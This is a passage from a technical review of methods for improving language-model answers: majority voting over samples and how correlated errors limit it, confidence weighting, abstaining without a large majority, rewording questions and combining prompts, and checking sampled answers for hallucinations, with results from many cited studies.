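For the same reason, the effective number alone does not give the vote's accuracy. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a case where all voters copy one common vote with probability *r* and otherwise vote independently. If each voter is right 60% of the time and *r* is 0.3, the majority of a very large group will be right 88% of the time (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 100%). The group's effective number is about 3, but the majority of three independent voters would be right only 65% of the time.

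### The correlation in real samples

In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between samples for three open models on GSM8K. It ranged from about 0.45 for Mistral 7B to 0.59 for Qwen2.5 7B, so 32 samples were equivalent to only 1.7 to 2.1 independent votes.

Predictions that ignored the correlation were far off. Qwen was right in 79% of single samples, so the independence formula predicted that a vote over 32 samples would score 100%, but it scored 81.9%. Mistral was right 43% of the time, and the formula predicted a score of 20.6% for the vote, which actually scored 42.4%. Yu and colleagues also used a statistical model that allows accuracy to vary between questions. Its predictions were within 1.5 points of the actual scores when they fitted it to the same questions, and within 5 points when they fitted it to half the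 questions and tested it on the rest.

They counted a vote as right only if more than half the samples were right. Self-consistency requires only that the right answer be the most common, so it would have scored at least as well. Most of the gain came from the first few votes. Yu and colleagues used four trial samples per question to estimate the correlation for a task, then set the number of votes from it. The rule chose between four and ten votes, which gave 96% to 103% of the accuracy of 32 votes.

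Voting across different prompts or models could lower the correlation between answers, because they would no longer all come from the same prompt and model, but they would still all be responses to the same question.

### Harm to most questions, with a higher average

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compares the accuracy of the vote with the expected accuracy of a single sample on each of the 198 four-option questions in GPQA Diamond. It uses 64 samples per question from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B.

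| Model | Single sample | Vote over 64 | Questions on which voting lowered expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

An invented test of ten questions shows how voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. Assume enough samples for the vote to settle:

| Number of questions | Samples that are right | Most common answer | Effect of voting on each |
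|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15% | Wrong | −15 points |
| 2 | 50% | Right | +50 points |
| 2 | 95% | Right | +5 points |

Voting raises the average score from 38% for a single sample to 40%, although it lowers the chance of a right answer on six questions out of ten. Those losses are small because the model was unlikely to answer those questions correctly anyway.

With four options, the possible gains are also larger than the possible losses. A right answer can lose the vote only if its probability is below 50%, so voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 points. It can win with a probability just above 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. In Bahuguna's results, the largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while the largest gains were 66 to 70.

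The headline figures make voting look more harmful than it was. The vote used essentially all 64 samples for each question, so its result was either right or wrong. A question counted as harmed if the vote was wrong and at least one of the samples was right. Qwen's vote was wrong on 63% of questions, so its harm rate of 57% mostly reflects how hard the test was for this model. Llama's accuracy on single samples was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

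The small rise in the average isn't reliable either. Bahuguna formed his hypotheses on 47 questions and tested them on the other 151. Qwen scored 31.8% on those 151 with or without voting, so its whole gain came from the 47, which were easier.

A system that knew which questions to vote on could do much better. Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would have raised Qwen's score to 48.6%, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the same samples were used to choose the number and measure the result. Bahuguna tried to make the choice without the key. His system drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. It scored 36.8%, almost the same as always voting, while using 63% of the samples. The rule saved computation but did not identify the questions where voting would go wrong.

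### Reasoning and repeated mistakes

Bahuguna's models lacked the separate reasoning mode in which many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this mode's effect by running Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B with it on and off. Comparing each model with itself rules out differences in training, size and architecture as explanations. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem on five benchmarks: three sets of mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond, and MMLU-Pro, a broad test with ten options per question.

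The main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If *n* samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the wrong answer *a*, it is

*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

If six wrong answers split three, two and one, *C* is (6 + 2)/30, or 0.27. If five of the six are the same, *C* is 20/30, or 0.67, and the shared mistake is much more likely to win a vote.

Reasoning raised *C* in all ten comparisons, two model sizes on each of five benchmarks:

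| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

A model makes fewer errors with reasoning on, so the remaining ones might just come from harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, and reasoning raised *C* in the other nine. The main evidence is that *C* rose in all nine, because several of the individual comparisons have large uncertainty.

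A plausible explanation is that long reasoning corrects more slips, which vary from answer to answer, than misunderstandings, which repeat. The experiment shows the concentration but not its cause.

More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which the spread of wrong answers could matter. When more than half the samples are right, the vote is right however the errors are distributed. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. That share includes problems with no right samples, where voting can't find the right answer, so the spread of errors could matter on even fewer problems than these figures suggest.

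The two effects roughly cancelled out in the overall scores. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples added 1.1 points for the four models tested with reasoning and 3.5 points for the four tested without it. The second group also included Olmo and Gemma models. But the reasoning models had fewer errors to begin with, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. When only a minority of samples were right, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without. Althoubi expected a difference in this direction, but it could be due to chance.

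Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors also explain why agreement failed to guide voting in Bahuguna's tests. That may be partly right, but a reasoning mode can't have caused the errors to concentrate in those tests, because neither of Bahuguna's models had one.

### Weighting votes by confidence

A plain vote counts every sample equally. A system could instead give more weight to answers in which the model appears more confident, so that a few high-confidence right answers could outvote a larger number of low-confidence wrong ones.

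In 2022, Wang and colleagues weighted each of PaLM's responses by its probability instead of counting them equally. Using the probability of the whole response lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 74.4% with the plain vote to 59.9%. Adjusting the probability for length gave 74.1%, practically the same as the plain vote, because the adjusted probabilities of different responses were quite close.

Althoubi ran a much broader test, covering seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, or 280 combinations. The methods used signals such as token probabilities, response length and the model's own verdict on its answer. None of the combinations was significantly better than plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five looked significant, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

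Weighting the votes rarely mattered, since weighted and plain votes gave equally good results in 98.5% of cases. In the rest, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. On MATH-500, the largest of the five benchmarks, the average improvement from weighting was 0.15 points. With eight samples per problem, weights have little chance to change a result, and Althoubi did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples before the vote.

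The weights may help so little because nearly every vote looks certain. Bahuguna compared the probability of the option letter that Qwen2.5 7B wrote with that of the next most likely letter. Even when a sample disagreed with the most common answer to its question, the typical odds in favour of its letter were at least 780 million to one. The reasoning before the letter seems to have already settled the answer.

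Confidence carried some information when Bahuguna pooled samples from the whole test. The odds exceeded about 22,000 to one for 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones. But the difference disappeared when he compared right and wrong samples of the same question. A weighted vote chooses between answers to one question, so it needs a score that separates right from wrong samples within that question. A score that only shows which questions are hard gives all of a question's samples similar weights.

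Some evidence does favor weighting the votes. Bahuguna notes that an earlier method, Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency, used signals that distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question. Still, the safest conclusion is that plain counting is hard to beat, and anyone proposing a weighting scheme should show that it picks the right answer more often.

### The price of a small gain

The number of tokens used in voting grows almost in proportion to the number of samples, while the possible gain shrinks as models improve. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) measured both for two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Flash-Lite, the smaller model, gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA from 20 samples, using about 20 times as many tokens as for a single sample. Pro rose from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 with 15 samples, using about 15 times as many.

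The result for Flash-Lite is too small to interpret, since 0.4% of the 250 questions is one question. Pro's gain is also small in points, but its error rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, and three samples were enough to reduce it to 0.8%. Paying three times as much to remove more than half of the errors could be worthwhile where mistakes are expensive, although the estimate is rough because so few errors remained on this benchmark.

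Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 dropped slightly beyond 15 samples. Loo takes this as a sign that extra samples add noise. But the study used a further model call to read the solutions and choose the most consistent answer, instead of counting votes, and the model may have had more trouble with a longer list. In a counted vote, more samples lower the expected accuracy on a question mainly when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

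Much of the computation is avoidable because most questions don't need many samples. Loo cites Adaptive-Consistency, a 2023 method that stops sampling once the answers converge. It used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. Stopping early saves the most samples when the model keeps giving the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

### Withholding an answer without a large majority

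Instead of always returning the winner, a system can require a minimum number of votes and abstain if no answer reaches it. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues studied this rule, with *n* samples and a threshold of *k* votes. They use three measures:

- accuracy, P(*C*), is the share of all questions that the system answers correctly
- yield, P(*C*) + P(*I*), is the share that it answers at all
- trust, P(*C*) / (P(*C*) + P(*I*)), is the share of its answers that are right.

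Suppose voting gets 74 of 100 questions right and 26 wrong, and a stricter threshold withholds 20 of the right answers and 22 of the wrong ones. Accuracy drops from 74% to 54% and yield from 100% to 58%, but trust rises from 74% to 93%, because 54 of the remaining 58 answers are right. Raising the threshold can never increase accuracy or yield, since it only removes answers. It increases trust if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

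The researchers tested the rule on 500 reports by heart surgeons and anaesthesiologists. They had Llama 3 8B extract three facts about each patient's heart before surgery, and compared its answers with labels taken from the reports by hand.

| Fact to extract | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of an ordinary vote | Trust at a strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of mitral regurgitation (a leaking valve) | 70% | 74% | 93% |
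| Severity of mitral stenosis (a narrowed valve) | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Ejection fraction (how much blood the heart pumps out per beat) | 94% | 94% | 98% |

An ordinary vote added at most 4 points, so most of the improvement came from abstaining. Similarly, when 50 copies of Llama 3 70B multiplied numbers without showing their work, voting did not improve accuracy, but stricter thresholds raised trust from 61% to 88%. On longer expressions with several operations, trust rose only from 48% to 65%.

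Answering only when enough samples agree suits work in which people can handle the unanswered cases, such as extracting data from medical records. It is less useful if the samples agree about as often when the answer is wrong as when it is right. On GPQA Diamond, Bahuguna found that when at least 75% of Llama 3 8B's samples agreed, their answer was right only 29% of the time, no better than when agreement was low. For Qwen2.5 7B, the answer was right 53% of the time at that level of agreement, compared with 34% at the lowest level.

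A threshold of 15 votes out of 20 would make the system abstain almost every time on both of the invented questions above. Abstaining prevents a probable error on question B, but on question A it withholds an answer that would usually be right. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, that answer will pass the threshold on nearly every attempt.

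## What is gained by rewording the question or combining several prompts?

Rewording a question can correct an error caused by the original wording, and combining several prompts makes the final answer depend less on any one of them. The gain in accuracy over voting among answers to a single prompt is usually a few points. It is much larger when the original question is unclear or the original prompt is poor, but combining prompts can add nothing on facts the model has to recall.

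### Making a rewording that keeps the meaning

The simplest way to reword a question is to ask a model to do it. *Paraphrase and Solve* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used the instruction "Paraphrase the following math problem". The same model wrote the paraphrases and solved them, so a better score could not come from a stronger model.

An older method is back-translation. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, translated each English prompt into seven German versions and each of those into seven English ones. They ranked the 49 results by round-trip probability and kept the most probable. They also mined new prompts from Wikipedia by collecting the words that link the subject and object of a known fact. On questions about people's religion, the mined prompt "x who converted to y" raised accuracy by 60 points over the handwritten "x is affiliated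 with the y religion". The two prompts differ in meaning, since many people belong to a religion without having converted to it.

A high round-trip probability makes a rewording more likely to be faithful but does not guarantee it, and a model's own paraphrases can lose information. In one school math problem that Zhou and colleagues examined, Howie buys two cupcakes for each of 27 people, 54 in all. GPT-3.5's paraphrase dropped the explicit statement that each person gets two. The share of correct answers fell from 80% to 25%, and the most common answer became 27.

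Reading every rewording by hand, as Mizrahi and colleagues did for their tests of prompt sensitivity, catches such losses but is impractical while a user waits. *Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used two faster safeguards. It told the model to keep all the information in the question, and it gave the answering model the original question along with the new one. Neither safeguard guarantees that the meaning is unchanged, but the second lets the model recover a detail that the rewording lost.

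### Replacing an unclear question with a clearer one

Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 "rephrase and expand" a question and then answer it, either in a single response or in two separate steps. Their aim was to improve the question rather than to produce several equivalent versions. One question was whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month. She was born in August, the eighth month, but GPT-4 sometimes took "even month" to mean one with an even number of days. August has 31, so the model could recall the right date and still give the wrong answer.

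The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, in per cent, on some of the ten tasks:

| Task | Original question | Reworded first |
|---|---|---|
| Was this person born on an even day? | 54.3 | 93.3 |
| Was this person born in an even month? | 58.1 | 84.0 |
| Which of two people was born earlier? | 98.4 | 100 |
| Common-sense questions | 84.1 | 85.5 |
| Join the last letters of four names | 21.4 | 86.8 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 65.0 | 89.8 |

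Guessing would score about 50% on the first two tasks, so GPT-4 did little better than chance on the original questions. Four other wordings of the instruction to rephrase gave averages of 87% to 89%, so the method was not very sensitive to how the instruction was worded. Weaker models gained less, and on a task about sports, GPT-3.5 and the open model Vicuna 13B did slightly worse with their own rewordings.

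Clearer wording probably does not explain all the improvement. Joining the last letters of four names is an unambiguous task, but it is hard to do without writing out the steps. Asking the model to rephrase and expand the question makes it write more before it answers, which can help in the same way as asking it to reason step by step. Deng and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary and report further gains from combining them.

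Rewording an ambiguous question more clearly can make the answer more accurate as well as more consistent, because the model already has the necessary fact. But the answer then depends on a single rewording, which may be worse than the original.

### Voting across several versions

Zhou and colleagues tested both the replacement of a question and a vote across several versions of it. Their method, Self-Consistency-over-Paraphrases, divides a fixed number of answers among the paraphrases and returns the most common answer overall. With 40 answers and eight paraphrases, each paraphrase gets five. These are GPT-3.5's results on four sets of mathematics problems, in per cent:

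| Problems | Original, 40 answers | One paraphrase, 40 answers | Eight paraphrases, 5 answers each | Eight guided paraphrases, 5 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.3 | 72.2 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| AQuA | 66.9 | 63.4 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| MATH | 59.0 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| MMLU mathematics | 52.8 | 48.4 | 55.6 | 56.5 |

Replacing the problem with a single paraphrase lowered accuracy on all four sets, by 3.5 to 4.4 points. Spreading the same number of answers over eight paraphrases raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3 points. Each set has about 300 problems, so a 3-point change is about nine problems, and the consistent direction is better evidence than any single figure.

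The prompt for the guided paraphrases included eight examples of paraphrases that had raised the share of right answers by at least 30 percentage points. Finding such examples requires problems with known answers. Because they are selected for improving accuracy and not for preserving the question's meaning, the selection could favour rewordings that add a hint.

Llama 2 70B also improved on all four sets, but most of its gain on MATH came from replacing the original wording rather than from using several paraphrases. Its score rose from 10.5% with the original wording to 24.6% with one paraphrase and 28.1% with eight.

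Zhou and colleagues emphasise the gains on hard problems, which they define as those GPT-3.5 got right in at most half of its answers to the original wording. These made up 31.3% of GSM8K, and guided paraphrasing raised the vote's accuracy on them from 24.5% to 40.6%. That alone would have added 5 points to the overall score, which rose by only 3.9, so the method must have lost about a point on the easier problems. As with asking a model to reconsider, the net gain depends on how many errors there are to correct.

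Unguided paraphrases helped even though they were about as likely to do harm as good. A random paraphrase raised the share of right answers by more than 25 percentage points on 11.7% of GSM8K problems and lowered it by more than 25 points on 13%. Zhou and colleagues explain the gain by noting that good paraphrases tended to concentrate the answers on the right one, while bad paraphrases mostly scattered them over many different wrong ones, which rarely win a vote.

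### What resampling leaves in place

Another of their problems shows why the wording has to change. Jenna has four roommates, they split a $100 monthly electricity bill equally, and the question is how much each roommate pays in a year. Five people live there, so the answer is $240. In 80% of its answers, GPT-3.5 divided by four and gave $300, and only 15% were right. Drawing more answers to that wording would have made the vote for $300 more certain. When the problem said that Jenna shares an apartment with four other people, 95% of the answers were right.

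This error looked persistent under resampling and vanished under rewording. To put the difference in general terms, let *p* be a model's chance of answering a question correctly, averaged over wordings, and let *τ*² be the variance of that chance from one wording to another. If a system draws *n* answers in total and divides them equally among *K* randomly chosen wordings, the share of right answers has a variance of

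*τ*²/*K* + (*p*(1 − *p*) − *τ*²)/*n*.

Drawing more answers shrinks only the second term, and using more wordings shrinks the first. Suppose *p* is 0.6, *τ* is 0.2 and *n* is 40. With one wording, the variance is 0.04 + 0.005, which gives a standard deviation of 21 points. With eight wordings, it is 0.005 + 0.005, which gives 10 points. A *τ* of 0.2 is plausible, since Zhou and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 20 points between wordings for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, although sampling noise probably accounts for some of it.

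Combining answers from more wordings of a question brings the result closer to the average over all possible wordings. If that average favours a wrong answer, adding wordings makes the result more stable but does not correct it.

Raising the temperature is not a substitute for rewording the question. Zhou and colleagues repeated the ordinary vote at higher temperatures on a quarter of the questions in MMLU and AQuA. Accuracy stayed at 49% on MMLU, while on AQuA it held at 68% and then fell to 64%. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, but they still spread around the same biased starting point.

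### Shuffled options and varied examples

In multiple-choice questions, the order of the options can bias a model's answer. Suppose a model's preferences among four options, based on content alone, are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 : 1, with the right answer first, and that the model multiplies its preference for the option at position A by 2.5. If the second-ranked option is at position A, the model chooses it with a probability of 50% and the right answer with a probability of 30%, so a majority vote over many samples with the options in this order will be wrong.

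If the options are rotated so that each appears in position A once, the right answer has the highest probability in three of the four orders and wins the vote. Averaging the log probabilities would remove the bias completely in this simple model, because every option gets the same bonus once. Rotation can't remove a preference for the content of a wrong option, which is why Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline however Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the list.

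In *Self-Ensemble*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) vary which options appear together as well as their order. They noticed that small models make more mistakes with long lists. On QASC, a set of science questions, Llama 3 8B was right 92% of the time with two options but only 73% with eight. Their method splits the eight options at random into two groups of four, has the model choose within each group, repeats this 20 times and averages each option's probabilities. Llama's accuracy rose from 73.2% to 80.7%, and two other small models gained about as much. The main comparison doesn't include shuffling the full list, so the improvement may come mostly from the shorter lists.

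Another way to vary prompts is to change their worked examples. Niimi (2025), in *Stable LLM Ensemble*, had Llama 3.1 8B predict the star ratings of 1,000 restaurant reviews with five prompts, each containing a different example, and took the median of the five predictions. At a temperature of 0.8, the median was no more accurate than the best single prompt. At 1.5, with examples chosen to be typical of the reviews, the median was 76.2% accurate, just above the best prompt's 75.6%, even though one of the five prompts scored only 27.5%. A median of five can stay accurate despite one very bad prompt, but it requires answers with a natural order, such as ratings.

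### Counting votes, averaging probabilities and weighting prompts

There are several ways to combine the answers, and they can disagree. Let P(*a* | *cᵢ*) be the probability of answer *a* under prompt *cᵢ*, and let *wᵢ* be the weight of that prompt, with the weights adding up to one. A system can return the answer with the highest value of any of these scores:

- weighted vote: Σᵢ *wᵢ* × **1**[*a* is the top answer under *cᵢ*]
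- averaged probability: Σᵢ *wᵢ* P(*a* | *cᵢ*)
- averaged log probability: Σᵢ *wᵢ* log P(*a* | *cᵢ*).

Equal weights turn the first into a majority vote. Here is an invented case with three prompts:

| Answer | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| All others | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The right answer leads under two of the three prompts, so a vote of their top answers selects it. Averaging the probabilities selects the wrong answer, 0.5 to 0.4, because its large lead under the third prompt outweighs the right answer's two small leads. If we swapped the labels "right" and "wrong", averaging would succeed and the vote would fail. Neither rule is better in general, because a vote limits the influence of one overconfident prompt but discards real differences in confidence that an average would use.

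Pooling sampled answers, as Zhou and colleagues do, is like averaging rather than voting on top answers. With many samples from each of these three prompts, about 40% of the pooled answers would be right and 50% would be the same wrong answer.

Weighting the prompts could correct the average here. If the first two prompts have equal weights, the right answer ranks first when the third prompt's weight is below about 0.22, but it is hard to know which prompt should get less weight.

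Averaging log probabilities punishes an answer that any one prompt makes very unlikely. Jiang and colleagues give an example with BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. They asked who developed DirectX, a Microsoft product, in three ways:

| Prompt | Log probability of Microsoft | Log probability of Intel |
|---|---|---|
| "DirectX is developed by …" | −2.21 | −1.06 |
| "… released the DirectX" | −1.77 | below −3.19 |
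| "DirectX is created by …" | −2.23 | −2.30 |

Converting these to probabilities and averaging them gives Intel at least 0.15 and Microsoft 0.13, because the first prompt favours Intel so strongly. Averaging the log probabilities instead ranks Microsoft first, with −2.07 against below −2.18 for Intel. In the invented case above, however, averaging log probabilities also fails, because the third prompt gives the right answer a probability of only 0.1.

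### How much factual knowledge different prompts reach

Jiang and colleagues began a line of research that uses variation between prompts as a resource. They argued that a single prompt gives only a lower limit on the facts stored in a model, since another wording might retrieve a fact that the first one missed. They tested 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's place of death or a product's manufacturer, with up to 1,000 examples of each. The smaller of two BERT models answered 31.1% correctly with the handwritten prompts, 34.1% with the best single prompt for each kind of fact, and 39.6% with a weighted combination of mined and handwritten prompts.

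Resampling could not have produced this gain, because BERT's probabilities can be read directly without sampling. Labelled facts did contribute, since Jiang and colleagues used a separate set of known facts to rank the prompts and learn their weights, which tended to concentrate on one prompt. Part of the improvement may also come from favouring common answers. For example, more than half of the people in the native-language questions speak French, and always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would score 22%. When every distinct answer counted equally, the gain was smaller, from 22.8% to 26.6%.

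At least one of the prompts gave the right answer for 52.6% of the facts. That is well above what the best combination achieved, but it overstates what better weighting could recover, because with dozens of prompts some answers will be right by chance.

### Weighting prompts without known answers

Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Ask Me Anything*, removed the need for labelled examples. Their method turns a task into ordinary questions. To judge whether the claim "John went to the park" follows from a passage, one prompt has the model rewrite the claim as "Did John go to the park?" or "Where did John go?", and a second has it answer the question from the passage. The method uses three to six such pairs of prompts, and each pair produces one vote.

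The first experiment was a plain majority vote over five of the standard GPT-3 prompts, run on the much smaller GPT-J. Compared with the average single prompt, the vote gained 2.2 points on one test of whether a statement follows from a passage and lost 2 points on another, RTE. The prompts often made the same mistakes. When at least one of two prompts got a question wrong, both did about 40% of the time. For two independent prompts with 60% accuracy, the figure would be 25%.

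Arora and colleagues therefore estimate how accurate each prompt is from how often the prompts agree, a technique called weak supervision. A simple case shows how this is possible. Take questions with two possible answers and three prompts whose errors are independent and equally common for both answers. If *pᵢ* is the accuracy of prompt *i* and *gᵢⱼ* is the share of questions on which prompts *i* and *j* agree, then

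2*gᵢⱼ* − 1 = (2*pᵢ* − 1)(2*pⱼ* − 1).

Three prompts give three such equations, which are enough to find the three accuracies if the prompts do better than chance. If prompts 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 60%. A majority vote would then be right 87.6% of the time, which is worse than using the first prompt alone. The best weights for independent votes are proportional to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Here they are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41, so the weighted vote follows the first prompt even when the other two both disagree with it.

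Two prompts that share a bias would often agree, and this calculation would treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Ask Me Anything tries to detect such links between prompts and adjust for them. This improved results on nine of the 20 tasks, by 2.2 points on average. But it can't detect a bias that every prompt shares, because the answers wouldn't disagree in a way that reveals it.

With this method, GPT-J matched or beat GPT-3, a model about 30 times its size, on 15 of the 20 tasks. The comparison favours GPT-J, because it had several rounds of questions and answers for each item while GPT-3 had one prompt with worked examples. Much of the gain came before any votes were combined. On the first of the two passage tests, GPT-J scored 25.0% with an ordinary prompt, 83.3% on average with the question format and 83.9% after the weighted combination. On RTE, combining the votes raised accuracy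 more, from 61.7% to 75.1%.

### Better confidence scores from the same answers

A prompt ensemble can also make a model's confidence in its answers better match how often they are correct. In *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles* (2023), Jiang, Ruan and colleagues presented CAPE, a method that paraphrases the prompt template or reorders the answer options and combines the results, without further training. They report better calibration, but not better accuracy, for instruction-tuned models, which are often overconfident.

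Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, show that combining several wordings can bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. They stated each fact in five ways and had models choose among possible completions. They scored each answer by adding up its confidence under the wordings that chose it and dividing by five, so an answer chosen by three wordings with a confidence of 0.9 each scores 0.54. For Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 27 points with one wording and 5 points with five. A lower score gives the user a reason to be careful, but it doesn't supply the right fact.

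### Prompts found by search

More recent systems look for prompts that work well together. *ELPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write new prompts in three ways: by analysing the failures of an earlier prompt, by altering and recombining successful prompts, and by concentrating on the questions that most prompts get wrong. To save computation, the system tests only the candidates it predicts are promising. It then selects several good but dissimilar prompts and weights their votes, with a minimum weight so that none drops out.

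Across six tasks, including fact-checking, sarcasm detection and school mathematics, ELPO scored 0.5 to 3.5 points higher with an equal vote than without voting. Fitted weights added another 0.1 to 6.6 points. With them, ELPO beat every rival method, scoring 96.0% on GSM8K, for example, against 91.7% for the next best. Search accounts for some of that lead, since ELPO already scored 93.3% on GSM8K without voting.

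The gain from weighting the votes is less certain than the gain from counting them equally. ELPO's written procedure fits the weights on questions and answers labelled the test dataset. If the reported scores come from the same questions, the weights had already been fitted to their answers. The published comparisons also test ELPO against single-prompt methods, not against the best prompt repeated as many times.

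### Comparisons with the same number of calls

Few studies compare varying the prompt with repeating the same one at an equal number of calls, but those available favour varying it. Zhou and colleagues collected 40 answers for each approach, although this count excludes the calls used to write the paraphrases.

*Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) compares four ways of choosing worked examples with one way run at four temperatures. The measure is mean average precision, which is high when the right items rank near the top. Varying the examples did clearly better in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the other four showed no clear difference. In a second test, varying the examples also beat four calls at different temperatures on six of seven datasets, but those calls contained no examples, so the examples themselves may explain part of the difference.

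In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had models judge Olympiad solutions that human experts had graded. Their ensemble makes 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones. For example, one specialised prompt checks whether each theorem's conditions hold, and another checks whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asked. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it.

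For comparison, Naik and colleagues ran the best single prompt 12 times and chose the voting threshold with hindsight. For both models tested this way, the varied prompts were more accurate and gave more consistent verdicts when the whole procedure was repeated. With one prompt repeated, the number of votes on a doubtful proof stayed close to the threshold, so the verdict could flip between runs. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt was no better than using an ordinary prompt.

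On one of the three sets of proofs, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5 35B's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on sound proofs and on flawed proofs) from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs on which three runs agreed rose from 77% to 92%. The prompts direct the model to different kinds of mistake, so they are not paraphrases. An automated search had also refined them on graded proofs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. That search used a different model and different proofs, which makes it less likely that the prompts were merely fitted to the test.

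### When combining prompts does not help

The possible gain shrinks as a model becomes accurate and stable. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 with worked examples in the prompt scored 98% on GSM8K whether it answered each original problem 40 times or answered eight paraphrases of it five times each. Paraphrasing raised its score by 2 to 4 points on the other three sets, but each set had 100 problems, so the difference is two to four problems.

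Adding weak prompts can make results worse. Arora and colleagues combined ten published prompts for T0, a model trained to follow such prompts. On RTE, the prompts averaged 64.6% individually, but their majority vote scored only 60.6%. Weighting the prompts by their estimated accuracy raised the score to 69.7%. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that adding more prompts did not always help, and that two or three mined prompts usually worked best when all had equal weight.

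Software can't count long or open-ended answers as votes. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) describes a workaround called universal self-consistency, in which a model picks the response most consistent with the majority, much as in Loo's tests. That choice is another judgement by a model, and it may be wrong or sensitive to wording.

For hallucination, the least encouraging results come from questions the model must answer from memory. A better question format helped GPT-J produce facts it had learned, but taking a majority vote across several prompts brought no further gain. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries answered here without documents, the format used by Arora and colleagues raised accuracy from 13.7% to 19.7%, and the vote scored 19.6%. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, the average prompt scored 44.2% and the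 vote 44.1%.

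## Can disagreement among answers reveal a hallucination?

Disagreement among a model's answers can reveal a hallucination if the error varies from one answer to the next, even when nobody knows which answer is right. If the model repeats the same error, comparing its answers won't reveal it.

### Checking each sentence against fresh samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, proposed an early detector that needs only a model's text, not its probabilities. The best version has four steps:

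1. Generate the response to check, at temperature zero.
2. Sample 20 more responses to the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. For each sentence of the first response, ask a language model whether each sample supports it.
4. Count "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and average over the samples.

Suppose a response includes the sentence "The Tarn Head lighthouse opened in 1887". If five samples support it, 14 do not and one verdict is unusable, the sentence scores 14.5/20, or about 0.73. A score near 1 suggests a hallucination.

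The other versions replace step 3 with a different comparison. One uses a small classifier trained to detect contradictions between two texts. Another finds the word in the sentence that appears least often in the samples, on the assumption that a name or date the model gives only once is suspect.

For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators marked all 1,908 sentences. About 73% contained an error. Manakul and colleagues scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve. Guessing would score about 73 out of 100, because the area for random scores equals the share of false sentences. The four-step version scored 93.4, the contradiction classifier 92.5 and the rarest-word method 85.6, while GPT-3's average token probability scored 83.2. All of these scores are high partly because the baseline is high. The four-step version scored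 67 at finding the true sentences, where guessing scores 27.

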